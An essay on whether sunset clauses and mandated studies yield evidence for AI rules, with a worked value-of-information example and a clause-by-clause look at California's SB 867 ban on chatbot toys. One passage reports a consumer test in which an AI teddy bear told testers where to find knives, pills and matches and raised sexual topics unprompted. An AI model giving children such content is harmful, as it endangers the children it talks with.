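# Sunset clauses and mandated studies: do they produce evidence for AI rules?

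## How a temporary law with a study is meant to work

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Some legislatures also order a study. They ban, restrict or permit something for a few years, tell a named body to find out what happens, and vote again when the time runs out. Legislators know little about the effects of what they are regulating at the first vote, but should know more by the second. Lawmakers writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have a practical interest in whether this happens, because they have to decide early.

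The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on which more than 100 independent experts advised, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too soon, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes David Collingridge, a British historian of science, who described a similar problem in 1980. While a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, makes the more general point that the conditions that favour knowledge often conflict with those that favour control.

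A temporary law with a study is meant to let legislators act while acting is still easy and reconsider the law once they know more. The expiry date ensures only that they reconsider it on a date fixed in advance, so the knowledge has to come from the study.

### The terms

A New York policy that restricts the state from replacing its workers with AI has a sunset clause and expires in July 2028. Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) traces that date to a last-minute deal Governor Kathy Hochul struck over signing the bill.

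A mandated study is a report, review or evaluation that a law or executive order requires a named body to produce. For example, under a 2025 Mississippi law, a state task force on AI regulation released its first report on 13 January 2026, according to the legislature's oversight committee (Mississippi PEER Committee, 2026).

A moratorium is a temporary ban on an activity or on approving it. For example, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported a pause of up to one year on environmental permits for large data centres in New York. A temporary permission instead allows an otherwise barred or doubtful use for a fixed period, usually with conditions and reporting. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) cites a 1987 New York law that authorised an experimental period with cameras in courtrooms.

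### From enactment to expiry

On paper, the legislature passes a restriction or a permission with an end date and commissions a study, assigning it to a body with a set question and deadline. That body collects data while the law is in force and reports some months before the end date. Legislators read and debate the report, then either let the law lapse or renew it, which can mean extending it, making it permanent or replacing it.

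Colorado uses this kind of process for its state agencies and advisory committees. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*, a new advisory committee can last ten years at most unless the legislature continues it. By 1 July of the year before its scheduled end, the committee must submit details of its membership, money and meetings, the proposals it made and what came of them, and its reasons for continuing. Analysts in the state's Department of Regulatory Agencies then assess its performance, and legislators decide whether to continue it. The July deadline leaves at least six months to review the submission before the committee expires.

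For a study to inform a renewal, the legislature needs to set a question whose answer would determine whether a particular rule should be kept. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026) lists four matters that a legislative committee must consider: existing federal and state law, federal attempts to override state rules, AI exceeding human control, and economic opportunities. These are sensible topics for legislators to study, but none of them is a question of that kind.

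Gersen describes a problem with collecting data under a temporary law. Some studies need only time and money, because they address a scientific question that doesn't depend on the law. Others observe how people and firms behave under the temporary rule and infer how they would behave under a permanent one. That inference holds only if people treat the temporary rule as permanent, and they have good reason not to. Firms given a two-year tax break will do things in those two years that they would otherwise have done later, so the measure looks more effective than it is. Firms required to make a costly change for two years may do as little as they can, expecting the rule to lapse, so the rule looks less effective than it is. Legislators who took such results at face value would make the wrong decisions about which measures to extend.

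Gersen gives a Bayesian argument, based on how decisions improve as information accumulates, for expecting the second vote to be better. Legislators voting again have at least the information they had the first time, so if policy depended on information alone, their later choice would be at least as likely to be right. The gain is largest when the first decision had a good chance of being wrong. If it was probably right, there is little to gain, and the second vote takes political effort and gives opponents a ready opportunity to attack the law.

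The same article describes two further benefits that have less to do with research. First, public alarm about a new risk tends to exceed what the facts support, and a temporary law lets legislators respond at the height of the alarm without committing themselves permanently. Second, lobbyists often know more than legislators and have reasons to hide facts that hurt their case. If lobbyists must return for a renewal, legislators can punish those who misled them the first time. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors pay in instalments and can stop at each one.

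Pairing a temporary law with a study assumes that legislators will use what they learn. Gersen concedes that they may give a measure little attention because it is temporary, in which case better information may not make much difference.

### The default at expiry

Gersen observes that a temporary law differs in form from a permanent one only in that it ends if the legislature does nothing. The effect of its ending depends on what the law did. When a ban lapses, the activity becomes legal unless another law forbids it, and when a permission lapses, the activity has to stop.

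The United States has had prominent cases of both expiry and renewal. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Bills to make the ban permanent failed, so it expired in 2004 and sales of those weapons became legal again under federal law. In 2001 Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law that gave investigators new powers, about half of which were to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended those powers for three months, then renewed most of them in March 2006.

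The default matters because opponents can stop a bill by blocking it at any one stage of the legislative process. When the First Congress debated whether a law on import duties should carry an end date, Elbridge Gerry warned that without one, the president or a single house could block a repeal. By the same reasoning, if a law does have an end date, the president or a single house can block its renewal.

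So the same findings can produce opposite results. Suppose a study of a product is inconclusive and the legislature splits evenly, so the temporary law lapses. The product then goes on sale if the law banned it, or comes off the market if the law permitted it. The side that prefers the lapse can also benefit from a late report, or from no report at all.

### Where the idea came from

Laws with end dates are at least as old as the US Constitution, which limits army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit by arguing that it would oblige Congress to deliberate about the army at least that often. The name "sunset", and the habit of attaching a formal review, come from the 1970s. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, took up the idea after frustrating attempts to reform the state's regulators, and in 1976 Colorado passed the first sunset law.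 Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. LegiSource's *Sunset Review* reports the Colorado regulatory department's claim that the term originated in the state, while the political scientist Lowi, in *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, says that Common Cause "innocently" stole the idea and gave it a more quotable name.

*Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry 2002), a Congressional Research Service report, describes sunset laws as having two parts: a threat to abolish an agency, which forced action, and a framework for reviewing what the agency had done. Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) counted 35 states that had followed Colorado in passing sunset laws within six years. A federal version passed the Senate 87 to 1 in 1978 but never became law.

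But by 1990, twelve of the 36 states had stopped using the process. McMurtry's list of reasons includes the cost of the reviews, heavy lobbying by affected interests, and fewer agency closures than people had hoped for. Texas is usually cited as the success. Its sunset commission counts 44 agencies abolished since 1978 and estimates a return of $42.50 on every dollar it spends, though it is assessing its own performance. In a 1992 survey, the states that reported satisfaction had tended to play down abolition, use the process to evaluate programmes, and fund enough staff for thorough reviews. These self-reports are weak evidence, but they suggest that reviewing agencies was more useful than threatening to abolish them.

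The sunset movement of the 1970s was mostly about bureaucracy. Its supporters suspected that agencies outlived their purpose and wanted legislators to check. Scholars later developed the separate idea of using temporary law to deal with uncertainty. Gersen lists "experimental or information-producing" statutes as one of several uses of temporary law, alongside stopgaps and responses to short-lived problems. Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, recommends experimental rules for new technologies and services, using platforms such as Uber and Airbnb as examples. Regulators would try a rule on a small scale, evaluate it after a fixed period and then revise it. Flückiger (2024), in *Tracing the Evolutionary Path of Experimental Law*, follows the idea through to regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms test products under supervision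 and relaxed rules.

In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) noted that interest in temporary laws had revived worldwide, but that there was little empirical research on them.

### What the arrangement is not

A review clause is one of two common provisions that contain only half of this arrangement. It orders an evaluation but sets no expiry. Since 1998, for example, US telecommunications law has required the Federal Communications Commission to review its rules for telecommunications providers every two years and ask whether competition has made them unnecessary. The rules stay in force if the commission finds nothing to change or does the review badly. Georgia, Indiana and Kansas ended up with something similar when they dropped automatic termination from their sunset laws but kept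 the evaluations.

The other provision, California's ban on toys that contain companion chatbots, expires on 1 January 2031 but orders no research (text on GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). Legislators will have to reconsider the ban before then or let it lapse, with whatever evidence exists at that point.

Ranchordás also discusses sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until a set date and until certain conditions hold. Unlike a moratorium, a sunrise clause lets the activity continue while regulators learn.

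### Three tests

It would be a mistake to assume that legislators who write an end date into a law are trying to learn something. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, studied the Israeli parliament and found both uses. Sometimes the temporary form suited the problem. At other times the government used it to overcome objections and avoid scrutiny, and government bills with sunset clauses passed at a significantly higher rate than government bills as a whole. That gap does not prove that the clause caused the success, because governments may attach sunsets to bills that differ in other ways. It fits the New York bargain over AI and state workers well enough. Stated intentions are a poor guide, then, and it makes more sense to judge a temporary law by what happened at the end of it:

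- Did usable evidence arrive before the decision? Evidence is usable if it answers the question on which the renewal turns and reaches the decision-makers before they decide. A fine report on a neighbouring question fails, and so does a fine report that comes out a month after the vote.
- Who produced it? A Colorado advisory committee writes its own case for survival, which is why it matters that somebody else then assesses its performance.
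- Did the decision follow it? Gersen gives an example of failure. Congress extended a tax credit for employers who hired certain workers, and made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring.

The last test is the hardest to apply. A vote that agrees with a study might have gone the same way without it, so agreement alone does not show that the study influenced the vote.

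Following a study's findings does not by itself make a decision right. Gersen limits the Bayesian argument to questions of judgement, where one answer is correct given the facts, and contrasts them with questions of preference, where people want different things. Most renewals involve both. A study of cameras in courtrooms could show whether witnesses testify differently when filmed, but legislators would still have to decide how much nervousness among witnesses is acceptable in order to let the public watch trials. Two legislators could accept every finding in the study and still vote on opposite sides.

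## When waiting for a study is worth its cost

Legislators who want the same things can still disagree about whether to wait for a study. While the study runs, a ban may keep a useful technology off the market, or a permissive rule may let a harmful one spread. Waiting is worthwhile only if the findings improve the later decision enough to outweigh the harm done in the meantime.

### Keeping a choice open

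Gersen's Bayesian argument gives legislators a reason to expect a better second decision, and Gersen therefore favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks. But the argument does not show how much better that decision will be, or how much is worth giving up to get it.

Economists who study investment have a way to calculate the value of waiting. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compare adopting a law to investing in a productive asset. Lawmakers spend resources now for benefits later, cannot fully recover those resources if the law turns out badly, and can postpone the decision. An investor in that position may do well to delay even a project that looks profitable, because they may learn in the meantime that it isn't.

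Economists call the gain from being able to wait option value. *Option value an introductory guide* defines it as an investment's expected value when waiting is possible minus its expected value when it isn't. Quasi-option value is the related gain from learning something new while delaying an irreversible decision. *Metis AI* (2026) credits that idea to a 1974 paper by the economists Arrow and Fisher, and explains that ordinary expected-value calculations underestimate this gain because they treat the decision as a one-off.

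*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Adner and Levinthal, lists three conditions for delay to create a useful option: a credible right to act later, a limited downside, and a later decision that matters. In its model of firms adopting AI, a firm that waits keeps its money and can watch the technology improve, but learns nothing about using AI in its own business. A firm that runs a small pilot pays for that knowledge and can still decline to go further. A legislature that passes a moratorium without ordering a study is in much the same position as the firm that waits.

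Messner and Polborn (2012) model voters who learn more over time about whether an irreversible project suits them. The chance to postpone always has positive value for a single investor, but it can harm a group of voters because the later vote may not go the way that is best for the group.

### A worked example

The value of information is the expected payoff of deciding after the study minus the expected payoff of deciding now.

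Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to permit a new technology for the next ten years. If the technology is harmless, permitting it yields a net benefit of 100 units. If it is harmful, permitting it yields −200. A ban yields 0 either way. Legislators put the chance of harm at 20%, so the expected net benefit of permitting it now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

Now suppose they could have a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. There are four possible outcomes:

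| | Study reports "benign" | Study reports "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is benign (80%) | 64% | 16% |
| Technology is harmful (20%) | 4% | 16% |

If the study reports "benign", the legislature permits the technology, which contributes 0.64 × 100 − 0.04 × 200 = 56 to the expected payoff. If the study reports "harmful", the technology is equally likely to be benign or harmful. Permitting it would then have a negative expected payoff, because the harm is twice the size of the benefit, so the legislature bans it and gets 0. Deciding after the study therefore has an expected payoff of 56, and the value of information is 56 − 40 = 16.

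That figure assumes that the study arrives instantly and that legislators follow it. Suppose instead that the legislature bans the technology for two years while the study runs, which uses up a fifth of the period, and that the ban lapses into permission if no usable study appears. Let x be the chance that the study arrives in time and legislators follow it. With probability x the remaining eight years are worth 56 at the ten-year rate, and otherwise they are worth 40. So the whole plan is worth:

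0.8 × (40 + 16x)

This beats permitting now, at 40, only if x exceeds 0.625. The moratorium needs a 62.5% chance that the study both arrives and counts.

That figure is hard to reach because x is the chance that the study arrives on time and that legislators follow it. If three in four such studies arrived on time and legislators followed three in four of those, x would be only 56%, and the legislature would do better to permit the technology at once. The plan's possible loss is also larger than its possible gain. It is worth 44.8, a gain of 4.8, if the study is certain to arrive on time and be followed, and 32, a loss of 8, if there is no usable study.

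The length of the moratorium and the quality of the study also matter. Even if x is 100%, when a moratorium takes up more than about 29% of the period, its losses outweigh the study's benefits. A two-year moratorium is never worthwhile unless the study is right more than 75% of the time.

A study of a fast-moving technology may become less accurate as the technology changes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the pacing of AI development, allows safety knowledge to lose value as AI systems become more capable. In one illustration, half of it survives each unit gain in capability. Learning early protects more of the development that follows, but stronger models may make later research more productive, and its results have less time to become outdated. Learning first would be best if knowledge kept its full value and research were equally productive throughout. In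 the example above, a study that was 80% accurate for the systems its researchers tested, but only 70% accurate for the systems on sale by the time of the vote, would not justify the two-year ban.

### When a ban is already the better choice

If legislators think harm is more likely, say 40%, permitting the technology now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. They would ban it even without a study, so they lose nothing by waiting. Permitting it only if a study reports that it is benign is worth 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 200 = 32. The study therefore adds 32 if its result is immediate, or 25.6 if it takes two of the ten years.

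In this case the study can justify lifting a ban that the legislature would otherwise keep. If the ban stays in force past its expiry date until a usable study appears, the plan cannot be worse than a ban without a study. If the ban ends on that date even without a usable study, the public may get a technology that legislators expected to do more harm than good. In that case, the plan is better than an indefinite ban only if x exceeds about 38%.

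### Harm and markets that are hard to undo

Besides a moratorium or permission for the full ten years, the legislature has a third option. It could permit the technology temporarily, study it in use, and withdraw permission if the study reports harm. If the chance of harm is 20%, the study is as good as one done during a moratorium, and permission is easy to withdraw, this option is worth 40 + 12.8x. That is 8 more than the moratorium for any value of x, because the public has the technology during the first two years, when its use is beneficial on average. A moratorium therefore needs another justification, and irreversibility is the obvious candidate.

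One possibility is that the harm continues after the ten years are over, so that a harmful technology does 300 in damage instead of 200. Permitting now is then worth only 20, while deciding after the study is worth 52. The moratorium beats full permission if x exceeds about 16%, down from 62.5%. A temporary permission that is easy to withdraw would still be slightly better than the moratorium until the harm reaches 400, where early use is worth nothing on average. Above 400, the moratorium is better.

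The other possibility is that a permission becomes hard to withdraw, because firms hire staff and customers come to rely on the product. Rebecca Kysar, who argues against temporary laws in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), describes research suggesting that people who stand to lose an existing benefit fight harder than those who would gain from reform. Kysar also notes that people tolerate risks they already bear, and cites the decades lawmakers spent trying to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes.

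Suppose an attempt to withdraw the permission might fail because the market is hard to undo. With the original payoffs, the moratorium beats the temporary permission only if x multiplied by the chance that withdrawal fails exceeds 62.5%. If the study is certain to arrive and to count (x = 100%), the chance of failure has to be above 62.5%. If x is 80%, it has to be above about 78%.

These comparisons assume that a study produces as much evidence under a ban as it would with the technology in use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from developing or deploying a technology more widely, from learning by waiting, which comes with the passage of time. Learning by doing risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw. Learning by waiting, which a moratorium mostly relies on, delays the technology's benefits.

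Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator cap how fast a technology can scale up and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. In their model, the firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. They prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case guarantee and that, under their assumptions, it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would always have reason to stick to. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar result for regulatory sandboxes, whose limits should move only when the regulator's own belief about safety changes. Both results are mathematical, and neither deals with a legislature that might miss its own deadline. But they suggest that a choice between "ban" and "permit" leaves out some of the better options.

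Irreversibility does not always favour waiting, because a legislature can wait either to permit a technology or to regulate one already in use. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes critics of early AI regulation who want it postponed until regulators know more. It contrasts their view with the Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. According to a draft of US guidance on regulatory analysis, quoted in CGO's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, delaying a rule may be especially costly when it protects against irreversible harm.

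In a climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), it can be best to wait before cutting emissions if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. It is better to act early if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be close. For AI, whether to wait for a study similarly depends on whether researchers can assess a system faster than it spreads.

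### The probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows that the chance of harm from a new technology is 20% and not 15%, and the answer is sensitive to the difference. This table keeps everything else in the original example the same:

| Chance of harm | Permit now | Decide after the study, no delay | Value of information | x needed to justify a two-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 70 | 0 | Never justified |
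| 15% | 55 | 62 | 7 | Never justified |
| 20% | 40 | 56 | 16 | 62.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25% |
| 30% | 10 | 44 | 34 | About 7% |

If the chance is below about 11%, the study is worthless, because legislators would permit the technology whatever the result. As the chance rises from 15% to 25%, the moratorium goes from a certain loss to being fairly easy to justify. Experts' estimates for a new AI system could easily differ by that much.

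The guesses could also err in either direction. Gersen expects the public to overestimate new risks. Kysar replies that people can also underestimate them, because they discount evidence against what they already believe and give more weight to immediate losses than to distant ones. A legislature therefore cannot simply lower its first estimate of a risk on the assumption that it was too high.

This objection is serious for anyone who treats 62.5% as an empirical finding, but it does less damage to the method. Legislators who order a moratorium are already relying on the study to be good enough and early enough, and the calculation shows how good and how early it has to be. It also helps identify the source of a disagreement. If one person puts the chance of harm at 10% and another puts it at 30%, discussing the study's deadline will not settle their argument.

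### Unsettled investment

Kysar's more practical complaint is that expiry dates disrupt planning. In its 2007 annual report, General Electric warned investors about a tax provision due to expire at the end of 2008, even though Congress had extended it all four times it had been due to expire before. Congress often renews such provisions late and backdates the renewals, so taxpayers keep records in case a lapsed benefit returns. Congress once let the research tax credit lapse for about a year and never restored it for that period.

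A temporary permission for an AI product could have the same effect. If firms hold back because the permission may end, the public benefits less from the early years, and the advantage of 8 over a moratorium shrinks. Kysar accepts, however, that firms can plan around a known end date, whereas a legislature can amend a lasting law at any time.

Some people support a moratorium on AI rules because they think it would encourage investment. Exformation's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from making new AI-specific rules for ten years. It argued that legislators' option to regulate discourages investment, so suspending that option "trades legislative flexibility for market certainty". It said five years would be better, because that would give Congress enough time to study the technology and write a national law. The option to regulate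 later has value for legislators, but it creates uncertainty for the firms they may regulate. AI can change a lot in five years, though, and any harms that emerged in that time would have to be handled under existing law or wait for Congress to act.

Private citizens also adjust to the timing of laws. Fagan and Khan model a crisis in which government action and people's own precautions work best together. If lawmakers move too early or wait too long, people may take fewer precautions. The example above leaves this out.

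### Lobbying that never ends

Each expiry date also gives lobbyists a reason to come back. Kysar quotes a member of Congress who, when asked why temporary tax breaks were not made permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" Kysar also cites an estimate that these tax breaks transfer about $30 billion a year to a few special interests. Reviews at expiry may therefore reflect who lobbied hardest rather than what anyone learned. Kysar prefers lasting laws that Congress amends when the evidence changes. Kysar's example is a US travel ban on foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into law in 1993. Congress amended that law in 2008, after scientific opinion had shifted. A legislature can therefore correct a lasting law, though in this case the correction took fifteen years.

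Frank Fagan, a legal scholar, has argued that recurring lobbying can be useful. His thesis, *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, models a legislature and a lobby, and finds that a temporary law can induce the lobby to reveal information that helps with later extensions. The legislature can hold back the full cost of a law until the lobby reveals more. Fagan's *Law and the Limits of Government* lists obtaining this information as one of three reasons legislatures pass temporary laws, along with reducing public opposition and pushing political costs onto their successors.

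The evidence that this happens in practice is thin. Fagan refers throughout the model to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. Gersen examined the same law. In theory, the prospect of a renewal vote should have made the industry more candid. Its witnesses told Congress that private markets could insure against natural disasters but not terrorism, and did not emphasise that insurers had sought similar federal help with natural disasters in each of the three previous Congresses. Gersen calls the episode "something of an embarrassment" for that part of the theory. Congress did renew the programme in 2005 on somewhat stricter terms, which is consistent with learning but does not show that the industry had become more candid.

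Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that Kysar's argument is compelling for tax but too broad to apply to all legislation. Kysar already makes exceptions for crises and genuine experiments, so the two sides are closer than they seem. A moratorium with a serious study would probably qualify as an experiment, but one that Congress keeps extending because firms keep asking would look much more like a tax break.

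Gersen adds that temporary laws need not require more political effort overall, because opponents have little reason to spend money repealing a law that will soon expire. In the worked example, however, the two-year moratorium can gain only 4.8 at most over immediate permission. If the extra lobbying at expiry costs more than that, the legislature should not have waited, however good the study was.

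## Whether a study is ordered at all

The worked example assumed that someone had ordered a study, but legislatures often don't order one. Research on temporary laws suggests that legislators seldom use them as experiments. California's 2026 ban on toys with chatbots in them has a firm expiry date but requires no research.

### Counting temporary laws

The broadest evidence comes from Israel, where Bar-Siman-Tov used several methods to study temporary laws in the Knesset, the country's parliament. These laws rose from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of them expired, although scholars had commonly assumed that legislatures rarely let temporary laws end.

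The full article, *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), finds evidence against the popular claim that temporary laws promote experiment and better regulation. An early version won an award from the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), a scholarly association. In ECPR's *2016 Giandomenico Majone Prize*, the jury describes temporary laws as a practical way to adopt policies on controversial issues or in a crisis, rather than the experiments that theorists had hoped for.

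These counts are limited evidence of learning. A temporary law may expire because a study was unfavorable, because the emergency ended, or because nobody got round to extending it. The expiry rate therefore cannot show how many of the laws required an evaluation, or whether members who extended one had learned anything since the first vote.

Temporary laws were already common in Israel before the pandemic. Shomrim, an Israeli news organisation, reported in *The political turmoil* that 100 of the 625 laws passed between 2015 and 2019 (16%) were temporary. *Sunset Legislation in Israel during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) found a dramatic increase during the pandemic, and judged temporary laws "the lesser evil" in a crisis compared with emergency regulations, the main alternative. That is a reason to prefer a temporary law even if nobody plans to evaluate it. The pandemic increase is better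 evidence of how parliaments act in a hurry than of how they treat a new technology.

Experimental laws ought to do better, since learning is their stated purpose. In *Better Regulation through Experimental Legislation* (2011), the Dutch legal scholars Rob van Gestel and Gijs van Dijck argued that the European Union's usual tools for improving its laws, such as consultations and impact assessments, produce "rather soft evidence". In their view, trying a law on a small scale for a limited time could expose side effects and enforcement problems before it became permanent. They also considered whether the principles of equal treatment and legal certainty are an obstacle, because an experiment usually gives some people different rules from others.

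In 2018, more than 50 Dutch statutes let regulators adopt experimental rules, according to a count cited in Ranchordás (2021), *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*. But the same article, which also draws on France and the United Kingdom, lists recurring faults: unsatisfactory evaluations, experiments cut short, political interference and little attention to method.

Ranchordás gives an example of a proper test. A government lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends on a set number of motorways, then compares traffic flow and air quality there with those on roads where the old limit still applies. Without the comparison, nobody could tell whether the new limit or something else had changed the traffic. If the chosen motorways were unusually quiet, the result might not hold elsewhere. Ranchordás warns that a badly designed experiment can still look objective,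 which makes it useful to politicians who have already decided.

Dutch drafting rules expect experiments to be evaluated but don't require a binding duty to evaluate them. Jacobs (2018) explains in *Experimentele wetgeving* that the people drafting an experimental regulation may leave the duty out and describe the evaluation in the explanatory notes instead. Jacobs remarks drily that whoever wrote the rules apparently trusts evaluations to happen anyway.

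Drafters who do include the duty have to use a model clause. It requires the minister to report to parliament nine months before the rules expire. The report must cover how well the experiment worked, what effects it had, and whether the minister thinks the temporary rules should become ordinary ones. An earlier version allowed three months, which Jacobs considers very short. The current clause is close to what a temporary law needs, though drafters can leave it out. It specifies who must report, to whom, by when and on what, and it ties the report to the next decision.

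In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed US environmental, health and safety regulation for programmes that commit in advance to revisiting a rule and also work to produce new knowledge for the review. They found few. One well-known example is the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards, and the science behind them, every five years.

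Of these studies, this study most directly addresses whether ordering research works, because it looks for programmes that order it. But the air quality standards stay in force if a review runs late, so they can show that a government can keep studying its own rules for decades, not how a legislature behaves when a rule is about to expire.

The research gives fairly good grounds for doubting that a law is an experiment just because it is temporary. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when a law does order a study, because the Israeli figures cover laws of every kind, including many that nobody intended to learn from, and the Dutch complaints concern the quality of evaluations more than their effect on later votes.

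### California's toy ban, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. It was one of 13 laws to protect children from technology that he signed together (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). The enacted text on GovBuddy is under 800 words, including the official summary, and most of the law itself is definitions.

The first section defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots, video game characters that talk only about the game, and voice-activated speakers that form no lasting relationship with the user. The section defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16.

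The second section bans anyone from manufacturing, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, offering one to a retailer, or possessing one with intent to sell it. The section repeals itself on 1 January 2031.

The law doesn't require any agency to study the toys, write a safety standard or report to the legislature before 2031, and according to the official summary it appropriates no money. It also has no research exemption. The phrase "internal research" appears in the definitions, but it covers only bots that serve solely as office tools.

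Read literally, the ban would stop a Californian university from building a talking bear to test with children, however good the bear's safeguards. Researchers could still study toys that families already own, because the law bans possession only with intent to sell. They could also work in other states. The risk of being sued may be small, since the Assembly privacy committee's analysis describes enforcement through civil suits by people injured by a violation. Those people can claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But a university would still face that risk, and one sentence in the law could have settled whether such research is allowed.

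The legislature had time to add a study requirement. The first draft, from the end of December 2025 (California Senate, 2025), covered toys for children aged 12 or under. Later versions raised the limit to under 18, and the final one lowered it to under 16. The legislature revised the definition of a toy several times, but every version kept the same expiry date and none required a study to be completed by 2031.

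Cost may be part of the explanation. The summary also marks the bill as needing no fiscal committee review, which in California generally means no hearing on what it will cost the state. Ordering a study of the toys would probably have triggered that review. No legislator is on record as leaving out a study for this reason, but any legislator who wants a bill to pass quickly has an incentive to do so.

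The state will collect some relevant data even if no study is ordered. A 2025 law requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027, and requires the office to publish data from the reports. The office could receive four rounds of reports before the toy ban ends. According to Wiener, another law, Adam's Law, requires companies to report threats of suicide and self-harm on AI platforms.

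Legislators may learn something from these reports about teenagers who use chatbots on phones and computers. They will learn little about a four-year-old with a talking bear, because such toys will be off the Californian market. A finding about one group may not apply to the other, and nobody has the job of checking whether it does.

### The case for a pause

The supporters' strongest evidence was a 2025 test of four AI toys by the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation. Three of the toys ran on some version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the committee's analysis, a teddy bear called Kumma reliably told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. It also explained how to light a match and brought up sexual topics unprompted. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, but companies were selling such toys for children as young as three.

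That is good evidence that some toys on sale had poor safeguards, but it doesn't show what happens to children who live with such a toy for a year, or whether a better-made toy would be safe. The other research the supporters cited was mostly about voice assistants, or adolescents using chatbots. For instance, the American Academy of Pediatrics in California cited a survey in which 33% of young people said they used AI companions for social interaction and relationships.

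Evidence like this makes a ban easy to defend as child protection. The academy argued that "children should not be the testing ground" for these products, and a parent doesn't need a study to keep a toy that talks about knives away from a child. If legislators believed the toys did more harm than good, they lost nothing by banning them.

But the supporters also promised that the time would be put to use. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, said in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* that the pause would give the state time "to get these protections right". Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the Assembly committee that policymakers and experts would use the pause to develop safety standards, transparency requirements and consumer protections, but the law doesn't specify which policymakers or experts.

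The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to this part of the plan in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). It argued that the ban doesn't resolve the safety concerns but "simply postpones them". When the ban expires, lawmakers will still have to decide how to regulate the toys, and they will be "no closer to a framework than they are today". They may face an industry that has invested too little in the meantime.

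The foundation's reasoning about incentives is hard to dismiss. The ban treats a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as one with no safeguards, so Californian law gives manufacturers no reason to compete on safety. Manufacturers who can't sell a toy will also learn less about how children use it and have less to tell the legislature. The foundation wanted the state to spend the four years working with manufacturers on safety standards instead.

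Its testimony overstates the point in places. "No closer" would be true only if nobody outside California learned anything, but toys that stay on sale in other states and countries can be studied there. SB 867 does not prevent officials from drafting standards with manufacturers during the ban. The complaint that the bill would cover AI tutoring tools was fairer when the testimony was submitted in March 2026 than in September, because the final text covers only physical products for play and a narrower age range. Keeping the toys on sale would not have produced a study either, unless somebody had paid for one.

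A more serious difficulty is that if the legislature does nothing by the end of 2030, the toys become legal again under this section, whether or not anyone has found out how to make them safe. In the worked example with a 40% chance of harm, a ban that expires this way beat an indefinite one only if a study had a better than 38% chance of arriving in time and being followed. That threshold is the same however long the ban lasts. Under SB 867, the chance depends on what universities, consumer groups and other governments happen to publish.

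Legislators still have more than four years to commission a study through a separate bill or a state budget, and they could extend the ban if the results came late. An extension looks politically easy at present, since the bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 to 1. It might look harder if a large toy company had a product ready for the Californian market.

### Body cameras and state AI laws

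California had already let one temporary AI ban expire. From January 2020 to the end of 2022, Assembly Bill 1215 barred police from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance with body cameras or their footage. A product test helped build support for this ban too. In 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of California's 120 legislators through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 26 of them with mugshots.

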